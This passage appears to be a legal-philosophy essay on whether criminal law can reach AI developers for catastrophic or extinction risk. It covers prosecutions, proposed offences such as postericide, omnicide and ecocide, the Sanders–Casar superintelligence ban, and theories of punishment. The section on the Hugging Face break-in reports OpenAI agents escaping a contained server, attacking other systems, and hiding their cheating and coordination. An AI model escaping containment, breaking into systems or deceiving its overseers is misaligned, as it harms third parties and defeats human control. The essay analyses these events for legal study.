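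In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". In Florida, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier demanded OpenAI's internal policies and training materials on threats of harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that, after the shooting, it found the suspect's account and gave the information to the police.

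A human adviser who knew what Ikner was planning might well be guilty, but convicting OpenAI is much harder. In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026), a defence lawyer, cites a 1967 Californian case about Lauria, who ran a telephone answering service. He knew that some of his customers were prostitutes and tolerated them as long as they paid. The court held that he was not an accomplice, because he gave them no special help and had no stake in their crimes. OpenAI could argue much the same about Ikner, and more easily, because Lauria knew who his customers were.

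Geltzer and Habenicht reach a similar conclusion from two federal cases. Staff at the website Backpage edited advertisements for prostitution so that they would look legal, and several of its officers pleaded guilty, went to prison, or both. FedEx kept delivering drugs for online pharmacies after officials warned it that the pharmacies were illegal, but it treated them like any other customer, and prosecutors dropped the charges four days into the trial. A general-purpose chatbot seems closer to the FedEx case than to the Backpage one.

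No charges from the investigation had been reported by October, when Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reviewed the state's campaign. By then Uthmeier had filed a civil suit and asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails. In September he said he would push for criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). This suggests he isn't confident existing law is enough.

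Even a conviction of OpenAI would do little to show that existing criminal law covers extinction caused by AI. The case depends on a person having committed murder with the company's help. If a superintelligence killed people without anyone asking it to, there would be no human murderer for the company to have helped.

### The Alien Chat convictions

A court in Shanghai has already sent AI developers to prison, though on a charge unrelated to extinction risk. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, a companion chatbot with 116,000 registered users, one to four years and the other to 18 months in prison, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*. The charge was producing and spreading obscene material for profit, under Article 363 of China's Criminal Law. Investigators classed as obscene 3,618 (29%) of the 12,495 chat segments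 they examined from 150 paying users.

The developers built their product on someone else's language model and wrote instructions for it, including one that "explicit sexual content is allowed". The court treated these instructions as evidence of intent. The defence says they were meant to make conversations livelier, and that the underlying model tended to produce explicit replies anyway. The appeal court postponed its hearing to get expert evidence on what caused the obscene output, and the appeal was still pending in early 2026.

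If the convictions stand, they will show that a developer can't always avoid criminal liability by blaming the machine. But the prosecutors had written evidence of what the developers wanted the chatbot to do, and no AI company is likely to have told its model that human extinction is allowed.

### Who is guilty when AI agents break in?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks more like the loss of control that critics fear. More than 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a contained server, and about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). If 700 employees had done this, prosecutors could have charged them.

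No criminal charge against OpenAI or its staff over the break-in appears to be public. The eight states' lawsuit, which cites the agents' behaviour, is a civil case. The main federal law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. One part covers reckless damage, but only by people who got in intentionally. OpenAI's staff could have run a test extremely carelessly without intending their agents to enter another company's computers.

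Prosecutors might try to treat the agents like employees. Since 1909, American companies have been criminally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Just Security's guide predicts that courts will have to decide whether this rule covers AI agents. Even if it does, prosecutors would have to show that AI agents can intend something and that these ones meant to help the company. That motive would be hard to argue here, because the agents went on to attack OpenAI's own servers.

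Later incidents could be legally more serious than the first. OpenAI disclosed six more in September. A company that has seen its agents escape and runs them again with the same safeguards is closer to Knoller's position after the thirtieth incident with her dogs. Running them again still wouldn't be intentional hacking, but it would be good evidence of recklessness if someone later died.

### The protester who pleaded necessity

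The defendant in the first criminal trial in San Francisco to grow out of the extinction debate was a protester. On 22 February 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, and other members of the group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the pavement a few feet away, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, but they refused to move.

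Kaufmyn planned to plead necessity, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin. In California, the defendant has to show that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and didn't create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid. She must also have reasonably believed that her act was necessary, and she can't have done much to cause the emergency.

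Her lawyer subpoenaed Altman to give evidence about the danger, but the court quashed the subpoena before the trial. Stuart Russell testified for her. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* reports that the jury rejected her necessity argument, so the judge apparently let jurors consider it in some form. In June 2026 they found her guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge dismissed the business charge on free-speech grounds. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

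Holdo (2026) notes in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that the physicist Max Tegmark called the trial farcical because a 69-year-old woman went to jail for a non-violent protest while chief executives who say their products may cause extinction did not. Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail for blocking a door, the same maximum Nolan could get under the Model Penal Code for endangering everyone on Earth. But prosecutors can easily prove that someone padlocked a door, and would find it very hard to prove that a training run might end the world.

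Her conviction doesn't show that the jurors thought AI was safe. A juror could have believed Russell completely and still convicted her if they thought she could have protested on the pavement, or that blocking one entrance for a few hours wouldn't make extinction any less likely. Jurors don't have to give reasons, so nobody can tell from the verdict which part of the defence failed.

An acquittal wouldn't have shown that OpenAI was doing wrong either. The jury would only have needed to find that a reasonable person could have believed the blockade was necessary, and reasonable people can be mistaken. OpenAI wasn't on trial and had no chance to defend itself. Its lawyers could have accepted that Kaufmyn acted reasonably on what she knew and still argued that the benefits of OpenAI's work justify the risk.

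## What new crimes have been proposed?

Nolan, the imaginary chief executive who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and approves the next training run anyway, would probably escape conviction under existing law, so giving him a long prison sentence would require a new offence. The most carefully argued proposal is McKinnon's crime of postericide, although she was thinking mainly about the climate. Émile Torres has proposed a crime of omnicide, campaigners want the International Criminal Court to try people for ecocide, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill would ban superintelligence outright.

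### When is humanity close to extinction?

Postericide is intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". McKinnon argues that near extinction can't be defined only by how few people are left or only by how soon the end will come. A few thousand people might be quite safe if a benign AI ran an artificial environment for them and helped them have healthy children. If a particle accelerator were going to create a black hole tomorrow and kill everyone at once, humanity would be near extinction today, with eight billion people alive. But our ancestors may once have numbered only 2,000 to 5,000, and a disease could easily have wiped them out even though no disaster was imminent.

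She concludes that whether humanity is near extinction depends on what is happening to people rather than on how many there are or how long they have left. Humanity is near extinction when an "extinction mechanism" is at work. This is a process fit to reduce the world's population very quickly, or to kill everyone in a short time, and that would drive humanity extinct if it continued. A person commits postericide by doing the kind of thing that creates an extinction mechanism or makes an existing one worse.

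In one of McKinnon's examples, the world's largest fossil-fuel company secretly pays scientists to find a way of cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere. By 2100 governments are desperate enough to let the company use it. Temperatures stabilise, but emissions hardly fall. Within 50 years a financial crash destroys the company, the spraying stops, and warming reaches 7°C or more. Someone involved may have committed postericide, but McKinnon doesn't say whether it was the scientists, the directors or the politicians.

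### Why punish near extinction rather than extinction?

A simple argument for the offence would be that near extinction is bad because it can lead to total extinction, just as smoking is bad because it can lead to cancer. McKinnon avoids this argument because a prosecutor would have to explain why total extinction is bad. Parfit's and Scheffler's answers might be right, but they appeal to things that international criminal law doesn't exist to protect.

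It does exist to protect people from mass violence and persecution, so she bases the offence on human security. Broadly understood, this means safety from hunger, disease and repression as well as violence, with good reason to expect that safety to last. An extinction mechanism destroys security for everyone it affects. She prefers to think of security as a public good, like clean air in a city. People benefit from it because somebody removes threats in general, rather than guarding each person individually. A prosecutor would therefore not have to prove that any particular person had nearly died.

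This argument fits a slow catastrophe best. If the cooling scheme failed, people might live through decades of famine and war. But if a superintelligence killed everyone in the same second, nobody would live through any insecurity. McKinnon could answer that people who will all die tomorrow have no security today, even if they feel safe. That seems right if the deaths are certain. If the chance of them is only 10%, the claim that people have already lost something comes close to Claire Finkelstein's view that being at risk is itself a harm, which there are good reasons to doubt.

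McKinnon also has to show that the offence belongs in international law. She draws on Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, who agree with Larry May that outsiders may step in when a state fails to protect its people, just as they may when parents mistreat their children. May requires the harm to be group-based, but Altman and Wellman require only widespread or systematic violations of basic rights, so the offence fits their view more easily. She also borrows the legal philosopher Antony Duff's idea that criminals must answer to the community whose shared life they damage, which in this case is humanity. On one reading, that community includes people not yet born, while on another, people alive now owe it to one another to keep just institutions going. The second reading is safer for a prosecutor because it avoids the puzzles about future people's rights.

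### Would postericide cover an AI company?

Postericide can cover people like Nolan, who intend no harm, because it includes recklessness. McKinnon follows Duff in distinguishing attacking people from endangering them. Someone who acts in order to put people in danger attacks them, while someone who knows about an impermissible danger and carries on endangers them. She would punish both, although she admits that international law so far has no crime of creating a danger.

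She models the prosecution on drunk driving cases. The prosecutor in such a case must prove that the driver's blood alcohol was over the limit, but not that he was likely to kill anybody on the empty road where he was caught. Lawmakers set the limit by looking at how often drivers at each level cause deaths. In a postericide trial, the prosecutor would similarly have to show that the defendant's conduct was of a type that creates or worsens an extinction mechanism.

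Nolan says that five other companies would have built the same thing, but this would not excuse him, because making an existing mechanism worse is enough for postericide. He also runs a large organisation that works systematically, which is how McKinnon expects most postericide to happen.

But the comparison with drunk driving fails on evidence of risk, which is what a prosecutor would need most. Researchers can count crashes, but nobody has data on how often a training run of a given size ends in disaster. Experts disagree about whether training a very capable model belongs to the forbidden type of conduct. McKinnon requires conduct that makes near extinction significantly more likely, a higher bar than the minimum set by Shue's conditions, but she doesn't say how a court would know when a case had met it.

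Nolan might also escape conviction under McKinnon's account of recklessness, which requires a person to be conscious of "the impermissibility of the danger", not just of the danger. Nolan knows about the risk but sincerely thinks that cures for cancer and ageing justify it. A jury could still find him reckless under the Model Penal Code if it disagreed, but under McKinnon's wording his belief might be enough to acquit him. She could easily fix this by requiring only that the defendant know about the risk and that the risk be unjustified.

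She acknowledges that her paper doesn't discuss the costs of prevention, which individuals should answer for a company's conduct, what would excuse them or how courts should punish them. She also leaves open how to count dangers. If each training run is a separate danger, each might be too small to qualify, even though 30 together would be large enough. It would make more sense to treat a company's whole programme as the crime, but then it is hard to say on which day the crime took place.

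### Omnicide requires a murderer

The philosopher John Somerville used the word "omnicide" for nuclear war, which he thought would kill everyone and so could not properly be called a war. Torres, who has written a history of thinking about human extinction, proposes making intentional omnicide a crime.

Hardly anyone would object to such a law. If a biologist were breeding a virus in his garage because he thought the planet would be better off without humans, the police should be able to arrest him before he released it, and the ordinary rules on attempts would let them. The offence might also cover an engineer who released a hostile AI because he wanted machines to replace humanity.

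Omnicide would not cover Nolan, who would be horrified if his model killed anyone. It could even miss some murderers. Suppose a sect made a plague to kill the rest of the world and vaccinated its own 500 members. The sect would intend to kill more than 99.99999% of humanity but not all of it, so a strict definition of omnicide would not apply. Postericide would apply, because killing nearly everyone is enough for that crime.

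Omnicide is the easiest of these crimes to define fairly because it requires intention, which protects people from prosecution over honest mistakes and disputed forecasts. A court would not have to decide whether a 10% estimate of extinction risk was sound or whether a cure for cancer was worth that risk.

### Ecocide and "wanton" acts

Ecocide, the mass destruction of nature, is much closer to becoming an international crime. In June 2021 a panel of lawyers, which Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow chaired for the Stop Ecocide Foundation, published a definition for the Rome Statute. A person would commit ecocide by doing something unlawful or wanton while knowing that it was substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. The damage wouldn't have to occur, so if states adopted the definition, McKinnon could no longer say that international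 law had no crime of endangerment. Substantial likelihood is also a lower standard than the near certainty that the Rome Statute usually requires when a person doesn't intend the harm.

An act is "wanton" if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. A mining company that poisoned a whole river basin for a few tonnes of gold would surely act wantonly, but a government that flooded a valley to provide half its people with electricity might not, even if it did as much environmental damage. A prosecutor doesn't need to make this comparison if the act is already unlawful.

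An AI offence on the same pattern would punish developers who recklessly disregarded a danger to humanity that was clearly excessive in relation to the expected benefits. The word "clearly" would protect developers who took a reasonable risk. But judges would have to decide how large a chance of killing everyone the benefits of AI could justify, and philosophers still disagree about that after years of work. Bostrom's models would be good evidence for the defence. The judges' task would be easier if national law had already banned the work, because they could then find it unlawful without weighing the benefits.

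Ecocide itself would be an awkward charge against an AI company. A superintelligence that covered the land with power stations and data centres would damage the environment, but one that killed us with a disease affecting only humans might leave other species better off. The panel included grave effects on human life in its definition of severe damage, so a prosecutor could argue that people are part of the environment, but that isn't the purpose of the offence.

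Vietnam made ecocide a crime in 1990, and Russia and Ukraine followed. Ukraine's law also covers acts that could cause an environmental disaster, and it carries a sentence of eight to 15 years. Ukrainian prosecutors have used it to investigate the 2023 destruction of the Kakhovka dam. France created a narrower offence in 2021 for intentional pollution with serious effects likely to last at least seven years. It carries up to ten years in prison. Belgium voted in 2024 to include ecocide in its new criminal code, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

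The proposal to make ecocide a crime at the International Criminal Court is far from being adopted. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally submitted it in September 2024, and it went to a working group of member states. If members couldn't reach consensus, two-thirds of them would have to vote for the amendment, and those that didn't ratify it could keep their citizens and territory exempt. The United States isn't a member, so even an AI version of ecocide would apply to most of the leading developers only if they acted on the territory of a state that had accepted it.

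### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A prosecutor who charged Nolan with postericide or a version of ecocide would have to prove that his work was dangerous. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, Congress would settle that question in advance, and she would need to prove only that Nolan had built or trained something the law forbids, much as she can convict someone of possessing a machine gun without proving that he was likely to shoot anyone.

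Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The Standard reports that the Senate version went to the commerce committee and the House version to the oversight committee. Both will expire when this Congress ends in January. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He hopes some Republicans will support it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

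The full bill's ban on superintelligence would be permanent, but its pause on advanced AI would last only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. On that description, a company might commit an offence by retraining its chatbot to stop helping poisoners. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

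The prison sentences of up to 20 years would apply to company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law, and to individuals who did so without working for a company, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, so a junior engineer would probably be banned rather than imprisoned. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, this means forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the offence.

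Some people who would have to obey this law support it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told reporters that his group wanted "a more measured approach".

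### Is it like building a nuclear bomb?

The sponsors describe 20 years as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That matches the maximum under 18 U.S.C. 832 for willfully taking part in the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power, or knowingly giving it material support. But the bill is lenient compared with two other federal penalties. The same section allows a life sentence for developing a radiological weapon without lawful authority, and 42 U.S.C. 2272 sets a minimum of 25 years and a maximum of life for a private person who unlawfully takes part in developing or making an atomic weapon.

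Sanders and Casar's proposal is stricter about the state of mind than the ban on atomic weapons, because it would imprison people for recklessness, while the ban applies to people who knowingly take part in making the weapons. Someone making an atomic bomb almost certainly knows it, because he has to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which have few everyday uses. But an AI company might create a forbidden system while trying to build a better programming assistant, and the same system could be useful to hospitals. Recklessness is therefore a natural standard, since a law that punished only people who knew they were building superintelligence would let off anyone who deliberately avoided finding out. However, a law that punishes people for ignoring the risk of building a forbidden system must define that system clearly.

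### Would AI already on sale be illegal?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. By the time they introduced the bill, they were describing AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered systems capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the government.

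The first version could well have covered chatbots that people already use, since they perform a broad range of tasks, including writing, translating, programming and answering exam questions, at least as well as the average adult. The second version is narrower, but it is still unclear which humans a system must outperform. A model that beats most adults at most mental tasks may still be worse than the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a domain. If writing poems, essays and letters are three domains, a good writing program is closer to meeting the definition than a robot that can plan a factory.

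A petition by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, avoids some of this trouble. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Chatbots now on sale don't meet that definition if they are still worse than some people at some things. But a system could be dangerous long before it met such a strict test. A system that was bad at poetry but better than any human at hacking and persuasion might be able to overthrow a government.

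The second part of the definition deals with such a system directly and is closer to the reason for a ban. But directly testing whether an AI could destroy humanity would be unsafe, so evaluators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests. Their inferences would be as open to dispute as the estimates of extinction risk.

The bill also forbids "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this ban puts existing products most at risk. According to Reason, the bill defines them as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

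The bill's sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading companies make now. Reason also cites an estimate by the evaluators at METR that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualification.

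A defence lawyer could answer that automating research means automating all or most of it, not just writing code for a scientist who decides what to study. American courts often resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so this argument might succeed. A similar argument about deception would be harder to make. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and coordination, as Axios notes, so a deceptive system probably existed in July. Read literally, the deception trait might also cover a poker program that bluffs.

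The bill's pause would stop new work on advanced systems and leave those already on the market alone, and Casar says he doesn't want to pause all AI. But the separate rule on precursors covers possession, so a company that lawfully trained a deceptive model in 2026 might still have to delete or change it once the law took effect. Its directors could commit a crime by keeping it.

### Could a researcher know in advance?

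Suppose Ines plans training runs at an AI company and wants to stay within the law. She can easily find out whether the pause applies to her. The House bill generally covers systems that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, The Standard reports, and the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) multiplied by each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, that gives

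6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>

operations, just over the limit. Ines can do this sum before anyone switches on a computer. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, and better methods may soon produce equally capable models with fewer operations, but she knows where she stands, as a driver does who has counted his drinks.

Ines can't do the same for the permanent ban. Engineers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting which new abilities it will have. She would find out whether her model could automate research when she tested it after training, and by then she would already have developed it.

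The recklessness requirement gives her some protection, because she would be guilty only if she was aware of the danger of breaking the rule. She could hardly deny that if her company had announced that it wanted to build an automated AI researcher. But suppose she was trying to improve a translation program and thought there was a 5% chance it would have a forbidden trait. Whether 5% is a substantial risk depends on how bad the trait is, which depends on how likely such systems are to harm us. The court would then have to take up the argument about extinction, which Congress was supposed to have settled.

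American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a clause that increased sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine the ordinary case of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court did not object to laws that require judging how risky a defendant's actual conduct was. A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence falls somewhere between these two kinds of law. It applies to a real model, but courts would have to judge what might develop from that model, and nobody has seen a superintelligent system. The list of six traits makes the rule less vague, though some of the traits are vague themselves.

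The approval requirement already in Sanders and Casar's bill is a better answer. If Ines needs a permit to train a large model, she doesn't have to predict what it will be able to do. She commits a crime if she starts without the permit, and she can't do that by accident if she has counted the operations. Officials would still have to decide which plans were too dangerous, but a mistake would delay a company and cost it money rather than send somebody to prison. If Ines followed an approved plan and her model unexpectedly turned out to be superintelligent, it would be hard to call her reckless, provided she reported it and shut it down.

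Training without permission sounds much less grave than endangering humanity. A 20-year sentence for it would need some justification beyond the missing paperwork, and the obvious one is the danger that made the permit necessary. But it is the only one of these offences that Nolan would know he was committing on the day he approved the run. The proposals compare as follows:

| | Postericide | Omnicide | Ecocide (2021 definition) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
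|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Creating an extinction mechanism or making one worse | Destroying humanity, or attempting to | Unlawful or wanton acts that endanger the environment | Building superintelligence or a system with a precursor trait; training or deploying advanced AI in breach of the pause |
| Mental state | Intention or recklessness | Intention | Knowledge that severe damage is substantially likely | Recklessness is enough for prison |
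| Threshold | A significant increase in the chance of near extinction | The death of all humans | Severe damage that is widespread or long-term | Exceeding humans in most domains, or being able to destroy or disempower humanity; one precursor trait; 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the pause |
| Victim | People whose security the danger destroys | All of humanity | The environment, with no need for a human victim | The public, with no need to show that anyone was in danger |
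| Penalty | McKinnon leaves it open | Depends on the law that adopts it | Up to 30 years or life, if the Rome Statute's usual penalties apply | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies |

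## Would AI developers deserve punishment?

If Congress made it a crime to train a large model without a permit, a prosecutor could easily prove that Nolan had done so and still doubt that he deserved prison. Even if she concluded that he did wrong, because the benefits he hoped for didn't justify risking everyone's lives, she would still have to ask whether he ought to suffer for it.

Retributivists think that people who commit serious wrongs deserve to suffer for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), they also hold that it is good in itself for a legitimate authority to punish wrongdoers proportionately, and that nobody may punish the innocent or punish anyone excessively. The entry describes a rapist whom an illness has made harmless. A judge could let him live on a tropical island and occasionally have him filmed in prison clothes,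 so that the public believed he was in jail. This might deter others about as well as a real sentence, but many of us think he should get something worse.

Suppose a treaty closes every large AI laboratory in 2032, and Nolan retires to Hawaii. He will never train another model. If he deserves punishment, there is still a reason to bring him back and punish him. Anyone who sees no such reason probably wants to punish developers only because of what punishment would prevent.

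Some positions fall in between. Negative retributivists think that wrongdoers lose their protection against punishment, but that the reasons for punishing them must come from some good it does. Communicative retributivists think that wrongdoers deserve censure, and that prison is at best a way to make the censure serious or to achieve something else. Their view may fit the case of AI developers best. Nolan could deserve a public verdict that he had no right to risk other people's lives, even if he would not deserve 20 years in prison.

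### Indifference to other people's lives

Retributivists agree most readily that murder and other intentional violations of important rights deserve punishment. They disagree more as the act's link to a violated right gets weaker and the person's state of mind gets less culpable. Nolan has killed nobody and hopes that nobody will die, so his case is far from murder.

Duff's *Criminalizing Endangerment* gives the best account of what AI developers who endanger others do wrong. Someone who attacks another person aims at the harm, which Duff calls practical hostility, while someone who culpably endangers another person shows indifference. The difference is clearest when no harm follows. If I shoot at you and miss, I have failed, but if I drive too fast past a school and no child steps into the road, I may be very relieved.

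Nolan would be relieved too. But for Duff, indifference shows in a person's willingness to take the risk and in the precautions he doesn't take, not only in a lack of feeling. So Nolan may lie awake worrying about extinction and still show indifference when he approves the run in the morning. He can even show it by failing to notice a risk that he would have noticed if he had cared about other people as he should.

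Indifference is usually less wicked than hostility, so Nolan deserves less punishment than someone who tried to kill everyone. It is harder to say how he compares with an ordinary murderer, who killed one person but might never have endangered a million.

Duff and Marshall (2015) point out in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* that lawmakers can have two reasons for making something a crime. They may want to prevent harm, or they may think the conduct is a harmful wrong for which people should answer in public. Speed limits exist mainly for the first reason. A driver who does 90 miles an hour on an empty motorway may endanger nobody, but a strict limit saves lives overall. A permit system for AI would be similar, and someone who forgot to renew his permit might deserve only a fine. A charge of recklessly endangering humanity would rest on the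 second reason. Nolan would have to answer for a grave wrong, so the court would have to listen to his excuses.

### Does a lucky gambler deserve less?

Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, meaning to kill. Dee hits and Dum misses. Courts would punish Dee much more severely, and the philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, asks why. The two men are equally wicked and dangerous. An extra penalty for hitting can't deter hitting in particular, because people who shoot to kill don't separately choose whether to succeed. Lewis thinks Dee's success is very poor evidence that he tried harder. We wouldn't sentence people by age even if older criminals turned out to try harder on average.

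Lewis then gives the best defence of the practice that he can. He imagines a court that punishes a risk with an equal risk. A man who gave his victim an 80% chance of dying must draw from ten straws, eight of them short, and he dies if he draws a short one. The lottery would be just as fair if an official drew the straws before the trial, or if the official re-enacted the crime with a volunteer and the criminal died if the volunteer did. With a re-enactment, nobody needs to measure the original risk. But the crime itself carried exactly that risk, so it can serve as the lottery without a volunteer. On this argument, the criminal should die if his victim died and otherwise get a short sentence.

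Courts already do roughly that. Lewis concludes that punishing Dee more than Dum is exactly as fair as making them both draw straws for the harsher punishment. He suspects that drawing straws would be unjust but admits that he can't explain why.

Lewis writes about people who try to kill, but his argument also seems to apply to people who are reckless. Suppose Nolan and his rival Vera train similar models with the same precautions. Nolan's model shuts down hospitals across Europe and kills 40,000 people, while Vera's happens to do no harm. If they had the same evidence and took the same risk, it is hard to see why Vera deserves less punishment. We would learn more from the disaster than from a bullet hitting its target, because nobody could measure the danger of such models beforehand. But we would learn that both models were dangerous, and neither Nolan nor Vera knew this when they approved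 the training.

The penal lottery fails when the risk is extinction. If someone's gamble caused extinction, no one would be left to try them, so courts could only ever try people whose gambles had turned out well. A legal system that is lenient towards lucky gamblers would therefore be lenient towards everyone it tried for risking extinction.

Lewis's lottery also takes no account of how many people are at risk if they will all live or die together. A man who gives one neighbour a 10% chance of death draws from one short straw and nine long ones. If he independently gives each of a million neighbours the same chance, a separate draw for each would make his own death practically certain. But if he creates a single 10% chance that all million die, he draws only once and faces the same risk as if he had endangered one person, though most of us think he deserves a much harsher punishment.

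The risk a developer took of dying along with everyone else does not count as punishment, though he might reply that it was his turn in the lottery. Punishment has to be something an authority imposes because of the wrong, and ideally it conveys condemnation.

### What if they sincerely think it is safe?

A developer who thinks the risk is tiny has an obvious excuse. He isn't knowingly gambling with anyone's life, and people generally deserve less blame for honest mistakes.

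Whether a mistaken belief is honest depends on how the person came to hold it. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is safe, but he reminds himself that it has survived many storms and trusts in Providence. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford thought the owner was guilty of the deaths because he had stifled his doubts instead of inspecting the ship, and that he would have been just as guilty if it had never sunk.

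AI developers have strong reasons to stifle their doubts, since their shares, careers and friendships depend on the work. Häggström suspects that some companies have a macho "we can handle it" culture around AI safety. But a scientist who has studied the arguments for years and finds them weak isn't like the shipowner, even if he is wrong and well paid. A court would need evidence that a developer had avoided learning about the risks, such as an order to cancel a test that might have delayed a release.

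Not every AI developer can plead ignorance of the risk. Häggström thinks nobody can credibly claim that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic are unaware of it, because they have talked about it so much.

### The "Anthropic Defense"

Elmore expects developers to use what she calls the Anthropic Defense, which she sums up as "the counterfactual made me do it". Developers who use it say that China would build the technology anyway, or that the race doesn't reward anyone for doing the right thing. She compares this defence to the plea of Nazi officers that they were only following orders, and predicts that it will sound lame when there are real victims in the room.

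Anthropic defends its own strategy in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It calls the strategy a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave that position to others. It also grants that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

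Anthropic's plea differs from the Nazi officers' because Anthropic claims it had a choice and made the better one, whereas a soldier who says he was following orders claims he had no real choice. If Anthropic's claim is true, its conduct was justified rather than merely excused, and it deserves thanks instead of punishment. Elmore's comparison obscures this difference, but she can still ask whether the claim is true.

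Anthropic might not reduce the risk of extinction even if it is more careful than its rivals. If a careful company's research lowered the risk by five percentage points, but its products made other companies hurry and so raised the risk by six, the company would increase the risk overall. Häggström's short history of the industry gives some reason to worry about this. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each new company could say that it was safer than the last, and the result was a race among four companies.

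A prosecutor could also ask whether a company acts as though it believes its own defence. Someone who joined the race only to make it safer would want laws that bound his rivals too. Elmore accuses the companies of begging for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, and of repeatedly weakening their safety commitments. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic could answer that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone worse, and that Amodei has since called on the whole industry to slow down. That answer is consistent, but it supports Elmore's complaint that the company will accept responsibility only "a tick above their worst competitor".

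Many developers make the simpler claim that somebody else would do the work if they didn't. Sam Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", a remark that Häggström traces to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this "the excuse from alternative cause" and rejects it because it would clear everyone in turn, which is also why a court might reject Nolan's plea about his five competitors. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else been ready to do it.

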